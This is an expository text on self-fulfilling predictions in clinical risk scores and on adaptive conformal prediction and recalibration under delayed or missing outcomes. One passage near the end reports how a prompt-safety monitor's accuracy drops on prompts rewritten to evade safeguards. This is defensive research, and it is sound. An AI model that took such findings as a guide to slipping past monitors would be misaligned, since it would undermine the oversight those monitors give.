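A prediction is self-defeating when it leads to treatment that prevents the event. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe models that predict death in hospital. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with comfort care, the patient may die because of the prediction. They give a similar example from banking, where a high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

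Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice when recalibrating a model. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients die with full treatment and 90% with comfort care, and that a model wrongly gives them an 80% risk. Doctors switch them to comfort care, 90% die, and the update raises the score to 90%, which then matches the records. A score of 40% would also have matched the records, because doctors would have kept treating these patients. Both scores are calibrated once in use, so outcomes alone don't show that the 90% score leads to 500 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

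### Patients without a score

One remedy is to leave a random group of patients unscored and fit each update only to that group. These patients still get ordinary care, and some get treatment for reasons other than a score. In the example, their event rate stays at 40%, so the update keeps the score at 40%.

Updating a model only on patients who had a score but went untreated can still make its predictions wrong. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, but half of them really have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk. If a doctor can tell them apart on sight and treats only the sicker half, the event rate among the untreated patients is 20%. The update then lowers the prediction to 20%, although the group's average risk without treatment is 40%.

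The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that its patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to women at high risk. Without the score, doctors would choose less accurately which held-out women should get aspirin, and more of those women would develop pre-eclampsia. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that a hold-out group confines the harm of inaccurate predictions to a few people, while the alternatives spread it over the whole population.

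They also work out how large the group should be. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. With $N$ patients, of whom $n$ are held out, let $k$ be the benefit that each held-out patient loses. The typical error of the updated score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and if everyone else's losses are proportional to that error, the total cost is

$$k\,n + \frac{c\,N}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad n = \left(\frac{c\,N}{2k}\right)^{2/3}.$$

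Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the best group size and the total cost both grow with $N^{2/3}$. A country with eight times as many patients needs a group only four times as large, so each patient is half as likely to be in it. The cost of naive updating or of never updating grows in proportion to $N$, because a larger population doesn't remove the bias.

The proof compares hold-out groups only with methods that leave some bias however much data there is. A good enough causal model might leave none, so the proof doesn't show that hold-out groups beat every alternative. In practice, doctors who have worked with a score for years also learn which patients it flags, and they may treat similar patients in the held-out group without being told to. That would lower the event rate in that group too, and the update would have a weaker form of the original bias.

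### Recording the treatment and modelling it

Liley and colleagues recommend modelling the effect of treatment where possible, and using a hold-out group otherwise. If a hospital knows that treatment halves the risk and knows which patients received it, it can double their observed 20% risk to recover the 40% risk they would have had without treatment, and it doesn't have to withhold scores from anyone.

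Doubling the event rate in treated patients gives their untreated risk only if treatment halves the risk. If treatment lowers it by a third instead, a 27% event rate among treated patients is doubled to 53%, when their untreated risk is 40%. The hospital's own records may not be enough to estimate the effect, because every patient above the threshold was treated and there is no comparable untreated group. If doctors do leave some high-risk patients untreated, they probably have reasons that also affect the outcome. A randomised comparison would measure the effect, but it means withholding treatment from people at high risk, which is more serious than withholding a risk score.

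Missing records do even more damage. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that the records may not mention an intervention, which is plausible for a phone call or a word of advice. Suppose that doctors treat all patients whose untreated risk is 40% but record only half of the treatments. Patients with and without a recorded treatment both have a 20% event rate, so a model that compares the two groups will estimate that the treatment has no effect and that the untreated risk is 20%.

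Older data could suggest an effect of treatment if a score was accurate before deployment and too high afterwards, but real drift would produce the same pattern. Liley and colleagues say that telling the two apart would usually require measuring patients more often, before and after doctors intervene. This burdens patients and staff and means storing more personal data.

They also suggest fixing the response to each score in advance (for example, "above 50%, stop this drug") so that its effect can be worked out. Doctors would then lose some discretion, and regulators might treat the rule as a medical device.

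### Keeping the old score in use

If withdrawing the old score is the problem, a hospital might keep it and add the new one. Liley and colleagues call this successive adjuvancy, in a part of the preprint that no referee checked and the journal version omits. Doctors first act on the old score of 40%, then look at the new score of 20%, which is the correct remaining risk. Because the new score is below the threshold, they do nothing more, and the patient keeps the treatment.

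With a threshold of 15%, the patient would need a second round of treatment, and perhaps a third after the next update. Liley and colleagues prove that, in a much simplified case with one modifiable risk factor, this process can bring everyone to almost the same level of risk, but they acknowledge that the cost may be arbitrarily large. Treating a frail patient repeatedly to reach the same risk as everyone else is hard to defend, and a second dose of a drug rarely works as well as the first. In other simulated settings, the scores moved chaotically and never settled.

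A simpler rule would be to treat anyone whose old or updated score is above the threshold. This protects patients from an update that goes too low, so the 40% patient stays on treatment, with no second round. But if the untreated risk really falls to 15% over the years, the patient will still be treated because the old score is too high, and updating the model can't change that.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

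Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* lists the work on naive updating and on the ethics of hold-out groups as inspired by SPARRA, a score that predicts whether a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital care within a year. It is the project page of one of the teams behind the latest version of the score. Public Health Scotland calculates SPARRA every month for about 80% of residents, and family doctors can use it to plan care for the people most at risk.

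Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 of the tool from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors had been using version 3 since 2012 or 2013, so they may have prevented some of the admissions it predicted. Version 4 was better calibrated than version 3, and where their predictions differed by more than ten points, version 4 was closer to the outcomes. These results could reflect a real improvement, but they would also appear if version 3 had helped doctors prevent admissions. If doctors prevented a fifth of the admissions among people with a true risk of 50%, the records would show 40%, and a new model that learned 40% would seem more accurate than one that predicted 50%.

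The size of this effect depends on how often doctors changed a patient's care because of the score, which admission records don't show. The AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.799, and doctors' reactions seem unlikely to explain all of that increase, since version 4 also uses more detailed information about prescriptions and diagnoses.

Public Health Scotland ran version 3 for about ten years without updating the model, giving it new records each month, and plans to do the same with version 4. This avoids the repeated swings and confines the risk to the switch between versions. Leaving the model unchanged may also reduce accuracy only slightly, since a model that Liley and colleagues (2024) trained on data up to May 2014 performed essentially as well in 2017 as in 2015.

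Recalibrating such a score could require a hold-out group of only about 1,600 people, who would go without a score. About 9% of the records in the study end in an emergency admission or death, and at that rate, by the approximation from the Covid section, 1,600 people are enough to estimate an intercept and a slope accurate to one percentage point. But a random 1,600 would include only about 17 of the 50,000 people at highest risk, whose care the score is most likely to change. To estimate their untreated risk with any precision, Public Health Scotland would have to deliberately hold out many more of them, even though they have the most to lose from going without a score.

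## Forecast intervals corrected by late or missing outcomes

A week-ahead forecast of electricity demand takes a week to check, and someone who forecasts every day has issued several more by then. The forecast does little to change demand, so its outcomes don't bias an update the way treated patients' outcomes do. The forecaster also knows which outcomes are still to come and has no reason to record them as negatives. In other settings, such as patient follow-up, some outcomes never arrive.

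Split conformal prediction fits its threshold once, so coverage drops if the model's errors later grow. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead proposes adjusting the interval after every outcome. Late and missing outcomes are a problem for this method because it relies only on whether recent outcomes fell inside their intervals.

### One miss and nine hits

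The method keeps a working level $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target miss rate $\alpha$. For each forecast, it takes the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of recent scores and builds the interval from that, as in split conformal prediction. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. The next working level is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

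where $\gamma$ is a step size that the forecaster chooses.

Suppose the target miss rate is 0.10 and the step size is 0.05. The first interval uses the 90th percentile of recent scores. If it misses, the level becomes 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, and the next interval is wider because it uses the 94.5th percentile. If it hits, the level becomes 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105, and the next interval is slightly narrower. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level stops drifting only when about one interval in ten misses.

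A larger step restores coverage faster but makes the intervals less stable. In the earlier example of a forecaster whose errors grow by half, coverage fell from 90% to about 78%. If all the stored scores date from before the change, the working level has to fall to about 0.03 to restore 90% coverage. With a step of 0.05, coverage recovers to about 86% after roughly 15 forecasts. But a miss at a level of 0.03 pushes the level below zero, which makes the interval infinite for about three forecasts. A step of 0.005 avoids these jumps, but the same recovery takes about 145 forecasts.

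### A correct average from useless intervals

The infinite interval is also what makes the guarantee work. It can't miss, so a level below 0 always rises again. A level above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

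With a starting level of 0.10, a step of 0.05 and 1,000 forecasts, the bound is 0.019, so the miss rate must lie between about 8% and 12%. This holds for any sequence of data, however the data shift.

The guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. A forecaster who knows nothing could miss exactly 10% of the time by repeatedly issuing nine infinite intervals and then an empty one. Adaptive conformal inference does almost the same if the step is far too large. With a step of 10, a hit raises the level from 0.10 to 1.1, which gives an empty interval. The resulting miss lowers the level to −7.9, and eight infinite intervals bring it back to 0.10. Only one interval in ten is useful, but the bound for 1,000 forecasts improves from 0.019 to 0.0011. Choosing the step to make the bound as tight as possible would therefore produce the worst intervals.

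The intervals can also miss often over a long stretch. With a step of 0.005 and a level of 0.10, up to 30 of the next 100 intervals can miss. If a calm market follows a volatile one, the old scores make the intervals too wide, and 800 hits in a row would raise the level from 0.10 to 0.50. If volatility then returned, all of the next 100 intervals could miss. The miss rate over all 900 forecasts would still be 11%, close to the target.

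### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on two kinds of real data, with a step of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. They first forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a standard model, refitted each day to about five years of prices. For comparison, they held the working level fixed at 0.10. They plot coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days for four stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than chance alone would explain, and the method did well on all 12 stocks. However, ten misses in a row lower a 500-day average by only two percentage points, so short failures may not show in these plots.

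The other test replayed the 2020 US presidential election, forecasting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties. Counties reported in order of time zone, from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when a new time zone began to report, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

The choice of score also affected coverage. For the stocks, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the volatility the model had forecast. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the size of a typical error changed with the market and the working level had to be adjusted repeatedly to keep up.

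### Twenty sequences instead of one

In both tests, each outcome arrived before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès named delayed outcomes as an open problem, which El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, address for forecasts made a fixed number of steps ahead. If the delay is $\tau$ steps, they use each outcome to correct the forecast due $\tau$ steps later:

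$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With a delay of 5, outcome 1 corrects the level for forecast 6, whose outcome corrects the level for forecast 11. Outcome 2 corrects forecast 7, then 12, and so on. The forecasts split into five interleaved sequences that never exchange information through the working level, though they all draw on the same recent scores. Each one is an ordinary run of adaptive conformal inference, so the original proof applies to it. If all the sequences start at the same level $\alpha_1$, combining them gives

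$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \tau\cdot\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This is $\tau$ times the original bound, because each sequence learns from only $T/\tau$ outcomes.

Instead of using the split, a forecaster can keep a single threshold and move it whenever any outcome arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove a bound for this version, in which the update moves the score threshold itself instead of the working level. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step of $\eta$, the bound is $1/(\eta T) + \tau/T$ in the notation used here. The table compares the split with the single threshold for 1,000 forecasts, a step of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10.

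| Delay | Bound with separate sequences | Bound with one shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

With a delay of 20, separate sequences could in the worst case miss 48% of the time, and bringing the bound back to 0.02 would take 20,000 forecasts. The shared threshold has a much better bound, but only if it is allowed much larger swings, which can make it overshoot. Suppose the errors suddenly grow and every interval starts to miss. Each miss that arrives raises the shared threshold by 0.045. This can't correct forecasts already issued, so about 20 misses arrive before the first outcome of a corrected forecast. By then the threshold has risen by 0.9, nearly the whole range of the scores. A step of 0.0025 would limit the rise to 0.045, but the bound would then be 0.42, slightly worse than with separate sequences.

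El Halabi and Brandt also bound the typical gap between the actual and target miss rates at a single moment, assuming that the data come from a stable random process. The bound grows with the average change in the ideal working level during the delay. If that change is $D$, the step that minimises the bound is $\sqrt{2D}$, or 0.10 for a change of 0.005. The formula supports taking larger steps when conditions change more, but the bound is of little use for estimating actual coverage, because even in the most favourable case it allows a typical gap of 32 percentage points for a change of 0.005.

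### Delay compared with memory

A ten-step delay matters a great deal if conditions change after two or three steps, but little if they last for hundreds. El Halabi and Brandt therefore divide the delay $\tau$ by the memory $L$ of the forecast errors, which is the time over which past errors remain informative. They call $r = \tau/L$ the delay-to-memory ratio.

In the simplest case, each error is a fraction $\varphi$ of the one before, plus fresh noise (statisticians call this an AR(1) process). The correlation between errors $\tau$ steps apart is then

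$$\varphi^{\tau} = e^{-\tau/L} = e^{-r}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{\log \varphi}.$$

If $\varphi$ is 0.95, the memory is 19.5 steps. With a delay of 20 steps, the ratio of delay to memory is about 1, and 36% of the correlation remains when the outcome arrives. If $\varphi$ is 0.6, the memory is about 2 steps and the ratio is about 10, so an outcome that arrives 20 steps late is practically useless for predicting future errors.

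To test the ratio, El Halabi and Brandt simulated sequences of errors without a forecasting model. Most runs had 7,000 steps, a target miss rate of 0.10 and delays from 1 to 40. They scored each interval by its width plus 20 times how far the outcome fell outside it, so a lower score is better.

They plotted these scores for processes with short and long memories, first against the delay and then against the ratio. If the ratio determines the scores, the curves for different memories should coincide in the second plot. The table shows how much the scatter between the curves fell from the first plot to the second. The last column gives the same measure for the benefit of scaling the intervals by current volatility.

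| Simulated errors | Fall in scatter, interval score | Fall in scatter, benefit of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 79% | – |
| Volatility comes in clusters | 46% | 50% |
| Two regimes with different means | 9% | – |
| Two regimes with different variances | 27% | 83% |
| Two regimes that differ in both | 10% | 84% |

When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference. Adapting only made the score worse, raising it from about 4.15 with the smallest step to 4.43 with a step of 0.128.

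For the AR(1) errors, the ratio predicted performance well. When it was below about 1, scores were generally better than with independent errors of the same variance, and large steps worked best. Near 1, the advantage disappeared and the best step fell sharply, often to the smallest value tried. With $\varphi$ at 0.99 and a delay of 1, the score was about 2.3. Part of that gain came from intervals that missed the outcome too often, since coverage was only 83% to 86% at short delays with this $\varphi$. With $\varphi$ at 0.95, coverage stayed close to 90%.

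Even a score of 2.3 is poor for errors this predictable. Adding 99% of the last error to the next forecast would leave errors with a standard deviation of 0.14 and lower the score to about 0.58. A low ratio of this kind therefore mainly indicates that the forecasting model has missed a trend or a seasonal pattern, and correcting the forecast helps more than adjusting the interval around it.

The ratio predicted the average score better than it predicted local failures. El Halabi and Brandt measured the worst coverage error in any window of 100 or 250 forecasts. For a given process, this error generally grew with the ratio, but at the same ratio it was larger for processes with a longer memory. A forecaster could therefore still face a long run of misses when the ratio is low.

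All of these results also rely on hindsight. For each process and delay, El Halabi and Brandt chose the step that gave nearly the lowest score, favouring those with at least 89% coverage. A forecaster has to choose the step before seeing the outcomes, and a wrong choice could do more harm than the delay. The long-run bound doesn't help with this choice, because with a delay of 40 and a step of 0.001 it is above 5, and a miss rate can't exceed 1.

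### When current volatility is out of date

In many series, large errors tend to follow large errors, but their signs are unpredictable. El Halabi and Brandt simulated this with GARCH, the same type of model that Gibbs and Candès used for stock prices. In this case, the memory is how long unusually high or low volatility takes to fade.

The ratio was less useful here. For the process with the longest memory, about 100 steps, the score rose from 3.86 at a delay of 1 to 4.59 at a delay of 40. It became worse than the score for independent errors between delays of 5 and 10, when the ratio was at most 0.1, so a forecaster who waited for a ratio of 1 would have noticed the problem far too late.

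Gibbs and Candès scaled the intervals by current volatility, and the ratio was a better predictor of when this helps. El Halabi and Brandt gave the method the exact current volatility, which no real forecaster has. Scaling generally improved the score when the ratio was below 1. At a ratio of about 1, scaling worsened the score for the long-memory process, and at 3 it worsened the score more.

Scaling an interval to the current size of the errors can make it the wrong width, because the interval applies to a later time. Suppose the errors have a long-run standard deviation of 1 and a current one of 2. Scaling gives a 90% interval of about ±3.3. With a memory of 100 steps and a delay of 100 steps, only 37% of the excess variance is likely to remain when the outcome arrives. The expected variance is then 2.1 instead of 4, so an interval of about ±2.4 would be more suitable. Scaling can also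 make an interval too narrow. If the current standard deviation is 0.5 and it returns to 1 by the target time, an interval meant to cover 90% of outcomes covers only 59%.

El Halabi and Brandt confirmed the cause by setting the width from the volatility at the target time, which cannot be known when the forecast is made. Scaling then helped at every delay, and at a ratio of 3 it lowered the score by about 20%. A forecast of future volatility should recover some of that gain, though they did not test one. Scaling by current volatility reduced the worst local coverage errors in nearly every configuration, even where it worsened the average score. Whether it does more harm than good at long delays therefore depends partly on how harmful a run of misses is compared with wide intervals.

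### Regimes and sudden shifts

The ratio explained overall performance least well when errors switched between two regimes. In one version, the errors averaged 0 in one regime and 4 in the other. If the regimes change every few steps, the last 250 errors include many from both, so the interval fits the mixture and the delay hardly matters. If each regime lasts about 100 steps, the recent errors come mostly from the current one, so the interval works well until the regime changes and very badly just afterwards. At a delay of 1, such changes affect only 1% of forecasts, so they barely influence the average score or the choice of step.

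A single sudden shift has no memory length to compare with the delay. El Halabi and Brandt raised the average error from 0 to 4 standard deviations for 800 steps, then returned it to 0. A forecast issued before the shift for a time after it will almost certainly miss, and no update can prevent this. A delay of 40 steps therefore causes about 40 misses.

Coverage fell further as the delay grew, but it didn't always take longer to recover. After this shift, the measured recovery time was 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, partly because the longest delays were run with larger step sizes. Recovery time is also a crude measure, because it is how long coverage over the last 100 forecasts stays below 89%, and a burst of misses remains in that window for 100 steps. A failure with a recovery time of 114 could therefore have ended much sooner.

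Discarding old errors faster helped after a change in the mean. Coverage recovered sooner with a window of 100 errors than with one of 250 in 24 of 28 settings. After a change in variance, coverage recovered sooner with the longer window in 27 of 35 settings. The shorter window was used with smaller steps in those runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window length.

### Outcomes that never arrive

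If an outcome either arrives at once or is lost for good, the forecaster can give more weight to those that arrive. Wang and Simeone set out an existing method for this intermittent feedback. If outcomes arrive with a known probability $p$, each one moves the threshold by $1/p$ times the usual amount. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected miss rate then differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{pT}.$$

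With 1,000 forecasts and a step of 0.05, the bound is 0.02 if every outcome arrives and 0.04 if only 5% (about 50) do. But with 5%, each outcome counts 20 times, so one reported miss raises the threshold by 0.05 × 20 × 0.9 = 0.9. Nearly every interval could then be far too wide or far too narrow while the average stays on target. A step 20 times smaller would steady the threshold but raise the bound to 0.42. The guarantee is also weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the possible patterns of arrival, so a particular run may do worse.

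The weights are right only if outcomes outside the interval are as likely to be reported as those inside it. Suppose patients whose outcomes fall outside the interval are half as likely to return for follow-up. The update settles at a reported miss rate of 10%, but the true rate is then about 18%. More forecasts don't reduce this error, and it can't be detected from the reported outcomes.

### A limit on pending outcomes

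Outcomes can also be lost because the capacity to track them is limited. A clinic can follow only so many patients at once, and a team of annotators can work on only so many questions. Wang and Simeone study a system that can track at most $K$ pending outcomes and never receives the outcome of a case it stops tracking.

When only a limited number of cases can be tracked at once, Wang and Simeone give each case a random deadline and track it until its outcome arrives or the deadline passes. If every new case were tracked until the slots were full, later cases could not be tracked until an outcome arrived. Outcomes that were less likely to be observed get more weight. For instance, if a clinic follows each patient with probability one quarter, each outcome counts four times. The chance of tracking has to be high enough to provide regular outcomes, but low enough that the slots are rarely full.

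When delays can follow any pattern up to a maximum $d_{\max}$, the best policy under their bound is simple. The system tracks a case for as long as necessary with a fixed probability, and otherwise doesn't track it at all. The expected gap from the target is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + (2e+1)\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{T}\right)^{K/(K+1)}$$

for scores between 0 and 1. With 20,000 cases and a maximum delay of 100, the second term is 0.46 for one slot, 0.09 for four and 0.04 for sixteen. Tracking every outcome could require 101 slots. Wang and Simeone show that a number of slots proportional to $\log(T/d_{\max})$, which is 5.3 here, is enough for the gap to shrink at the same rate as with unlimited tracking. That describes how the bound scales, and doesn't mean that five slots make the two equally accurate.

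If the delays are independent and their distribution is known, the system can stop waiting for outcomes that are unlikely to arrive soon. The bound then depends on the average delay instead of the maximum.

Wang and Simeone tested the method on four tasks with simulated delays. Each task has its own loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that the model fails to mark, and the target is a limit on that loss. The last column shows how many slots the method needed for its outputs to be about as small as with unlimited tracking.

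| Task | Cases | Target loss | Average delay | Slots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking tumours in medical images | 2,151 | 0.10 | 32 | 32 |
| Answering questions | 3,610 | 0.30 | 30 | 32 |
| Classifying images | 20,000 | 0.02 | 16 | More than any number tried |
| Choosing radio beams | 20,000 | 0.20 | 20 | 8 |

Unlimited tracking follows about as many cases at a time as the average delay, and on the tumour and question tasks, the limited method needed about that many slots to produce equally small outputs. Far fewer slots were enough to bring the loss near the target. With eight slots, the tumour model's loss stayed close to 0.10 for average delays from 8 to 128 cases. However, having few slots made the outputs larger. On the radio task, the method chose about 7 of the 11 beams with a single slot.

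A simpler policy of tracking the most recent cases failed when there were few slots. With one slot on the tumour task, the policy could receive an outcome only if it arrived within the same round, which happens about once in 100,000 cases under the simulated delays, so the policy was easy to beat. With eight slots, it received about 2% of outcomes, or roughly 40, and reached the target.

The better-informed policy, which is designed for independent delays, did poorly when delays came in long spells, as they might if a laboratory fell behind for weeks. On the image task with four slots, it produced almost twice the target loss. The version that assumes only a maximum delay stayed close to the target, though its outputs were larger than with unlimited tracking. Someone who doesn't know how delays behave would do better with this second version.

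### Asking for an outcome instead of predicting

Sometimes a learner can choose which outcomes to observe, but only by not making a prediction in those cases. For example, a small model that screens prompts for safety risks may either classify a prompt itself or pass it to a person, and the correct label becomes known only if the person reviews it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, in which the learner gets no feedback on its own predictions.

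Their method sends each case for labelling with a fixed probability. Each label it gets back shows which candidate thresholds would have produced a set containing that label. A threshold gets a reward of $1 - m(1-\beta)$ if its set would have contained the label and 0 if not, where $m$ runs from 0 for the smallest set to 1 for a set of every possible label, and $\beta$ acts as the coverage target. With $\beta$ at 0.90, the full set always gets a reward of 0.90, so the smallest set has a higher average reward only if it contains the label more than 90% of the time. The method then chooses thresholds at random, favouring those with higher estimated rewards.

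For $T$ cases and $|M|$ candidate thresholds, the method asks for an expected share of $T^{-1/3}$ of the labels. Skalse and colleagues count every request as a miss and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] \ge \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

This holds for any sequence of cases, as long as the cases don't depend on the learner's choices. The table shows the loss with 32 candidate thresholds.

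| Cases | Labels requested | Possible shortfall in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0.47 |
| 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 0.05 |

For a target of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is therefore only 66% after 8,000 cases. The guarantee sets no upper limit on coverage or set size, so a learner that always listed every label would satisfy it. The reward favors small sets, but the benchmark is the best single threshold for the whole sequence. If the first half is easy and the second half hard, that threshold may suit neither half.

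In experiments with digits and small photographs, Skalse and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and used them on another, or on damaged images. Coverage was always above the guaranteed level and often above the target, so the prediction sets were larger than necessary. A version that adjusts $\beta$ using past requests came closer to the target, especially on the harder datasets.

They also tested the method on a safety monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy was 79% on those and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With $\beta$ at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets for the rewritten prompts contained about 3 of the 14 classes on average, and coverage was 72%. With 8 thresholds, they contained nearly 6 classes and coverage was 78%, so the sets with 64 thresholds were smaller partly because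 they included the correct class less often.

Adaptive conformal inference, which received the correct label after every prompt, produced smaller sets at the same coverage. Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small, given that their method used only about 5% of the labels, or roughly 345 for the 6,404 rewritten prompts. That greatly reduces the labeling needed for a monitor with no other source of labels. But a set of three classes may include both "safe" and a kind of risk, and the operator must then decide whether to block the prompt.

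## Online recalibration with guarantees that assume no fixed distribution

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the average miss rate of its intervals near a target for any sequence of data. Some recalibration methods offer similar guarantees for probabilities. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, tested several of them on a stream of cat and dog photographs. They trained a network that labelled 89.6% of 2,000 test pictures correctly, then shuffled those pictures and replayed them 100 times, for 200,000 steps. After step 100,000 they flipped each label with probability 0.2 but left the network's outputs unchanged.

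This is a conditional shift, and a map fitted before the change can't account for it. If a share $r$ of the pictures with a given score were labeled "dog" before the change, the share afterwards is $0.8r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.2 + 0.6r$. Suppose 90% of the pictures with a score of 0.95 are labeled "dog" before the change. A map fitted then correctly turns 0.95 into 0.90. After the change, the share drops to 74%, so the map's output is 16 points too high.

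At each step $t$, an online recalibrator receives the network's score $q_t$ for one picture, issues its own probability $p_t$, sees the label $y_t$ and adjusts itself before the next picture. The guarantees hold however the labels are produced, even if an opponent who knows the method and the whole history chooses them, as long as the opponent can't see $p_t$ before choosing $y_t$.

### Regret and calibration error on a stream

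If the labels needn't come from any distribution, there may be no true probability to aim for, so the theory compares losses instead. Regret is the average loss of the issued probabilities minus the average loss of some alternative. For a family of maps $g$, such as all Platt maps, it is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{g}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(g(q_t),y_t\big).$$

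Regret here is measured against the best single recalibration map that could have been fitted after seeing all the labels, so low regret means that the recalibrator did almost as well as that map. Regret can also be measured against the unchanged model.

Online calibration error is the usual gap, computed on the stream itself. If the recalibrator issued the value $v$ on $n_v$ occasions, and the event happened on a share $\bar y_v$ of them,

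$$K = \sum_{v}\frac{n_v}{T}\,\big|v-\bar y_v\big|.$$

### Why calibration needs a random draw

No deterministic forecaster can keep this error low against every sequence. An opponent who can predict each forecast can make it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and make it rain whenever it is lower. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between forecasts.

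One method is to choose at random between two neighbouring forecasts. For example, a forecaster might use only multiples of 10%. If it has rained on three more of the 70% days than the forecasts implied, and on one fewer of the 80% days, the forecaster next says 70% with probability one quarter and 80% with probability three quarters. Rain then tends to increase the error at 70% and reduce the error at 80%, and a dry day does the opposite. Weighted by the size of the existing errors, the two effects nearly cancel in both cases, and a finer grid makes the remainder smaller. Unless some forecast has been exactly right so far, there is always a neighbouring pair with too much rain at the lower forecast and too little at the higher one, because it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0% implies or more often than a forecast of 100% implies.

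The trouble with this result is that a forecaster can be calibrated without any information about the weather. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain on the rainy days and 25% on the sunny ones is miscalibrated, but has a better Brier score (0.0625) than a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day (0.25). They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration.

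### Replacing a score with its own track record

Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. They call the sorting term of the Brier score the refinement score. Someone who knew all the outcomes could remove the calibration error by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event among the cases that received it, leaving a Brier score equal to the refinement score. To "calibeat" a forecaster is to match that Brier score online, without knowing future outcomes.

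The simplest method takes one line. Replace each score with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the model gave that score:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{earlier events with score } q_t}{\text{earlier cases with score } q_t}.$$

If the network has given 0.95 to 200 pictures so far and 180 were dogs, the next picture with that score gets 0.90. With $s$ different scores, Hu and colleagues' version of the theorem gives

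$$\text{Brier}(r) \;\le\; \text{Brier}(q) - \text{squared calibration error}(q) + \frac{s\,(\log T + 1)}{T}.$$

The last term accounts for the excess loss from learning. The $n$th outcome for a score moves its average by at most $1/n$, and the proof shows that it adds at most $1/n$ to the total excess loss. These additions sum to at most $\log n + 1$ for each score. With 20 scores, the term is 0.0013 after 200,000 steps, but after 1,000 steps it is 0.16, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

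The number of different scores has to be small. If every picture had its own score, each frequency would be based on a single label and the refinement score would be zero, which would be impossible to match. So if a network outputs scores with many decimal places, they must be rounded first, which discards any ranking within a bin.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent, in the worst case, to minimising regret. For a single score, the task is to do nearly as well as the best constant probability in hindsight, which many existing algorithms already do. This equivalence recovers the logarithmic rate for both the Brier score and the log loss, and extends calibeating to other proper losses.

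### Half the damage repaired

The guarantee is weaker than it looks when the data change once and stay changed. Of the pictures with a score of 0.95, 90% were labeled as dogs in the first half of the stream and 74% in the second. If each half has 10,000 of these pictures, the running frequency is still 0.82 at the end, eight points too high, because it gives the old labels as much weight as the new ones.

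| Probability issued for these pictures | Excess Brier score over the whole stream |
|---|---|
| Map fitted before the change (0.90 throughout) | 0.0128 |
| Running frequency | 0.0064 |
| Best constant in hindsight (0.82 throughout) | 0.0064 |
| Frequency among the latest 1,000 | about 0.0006 |

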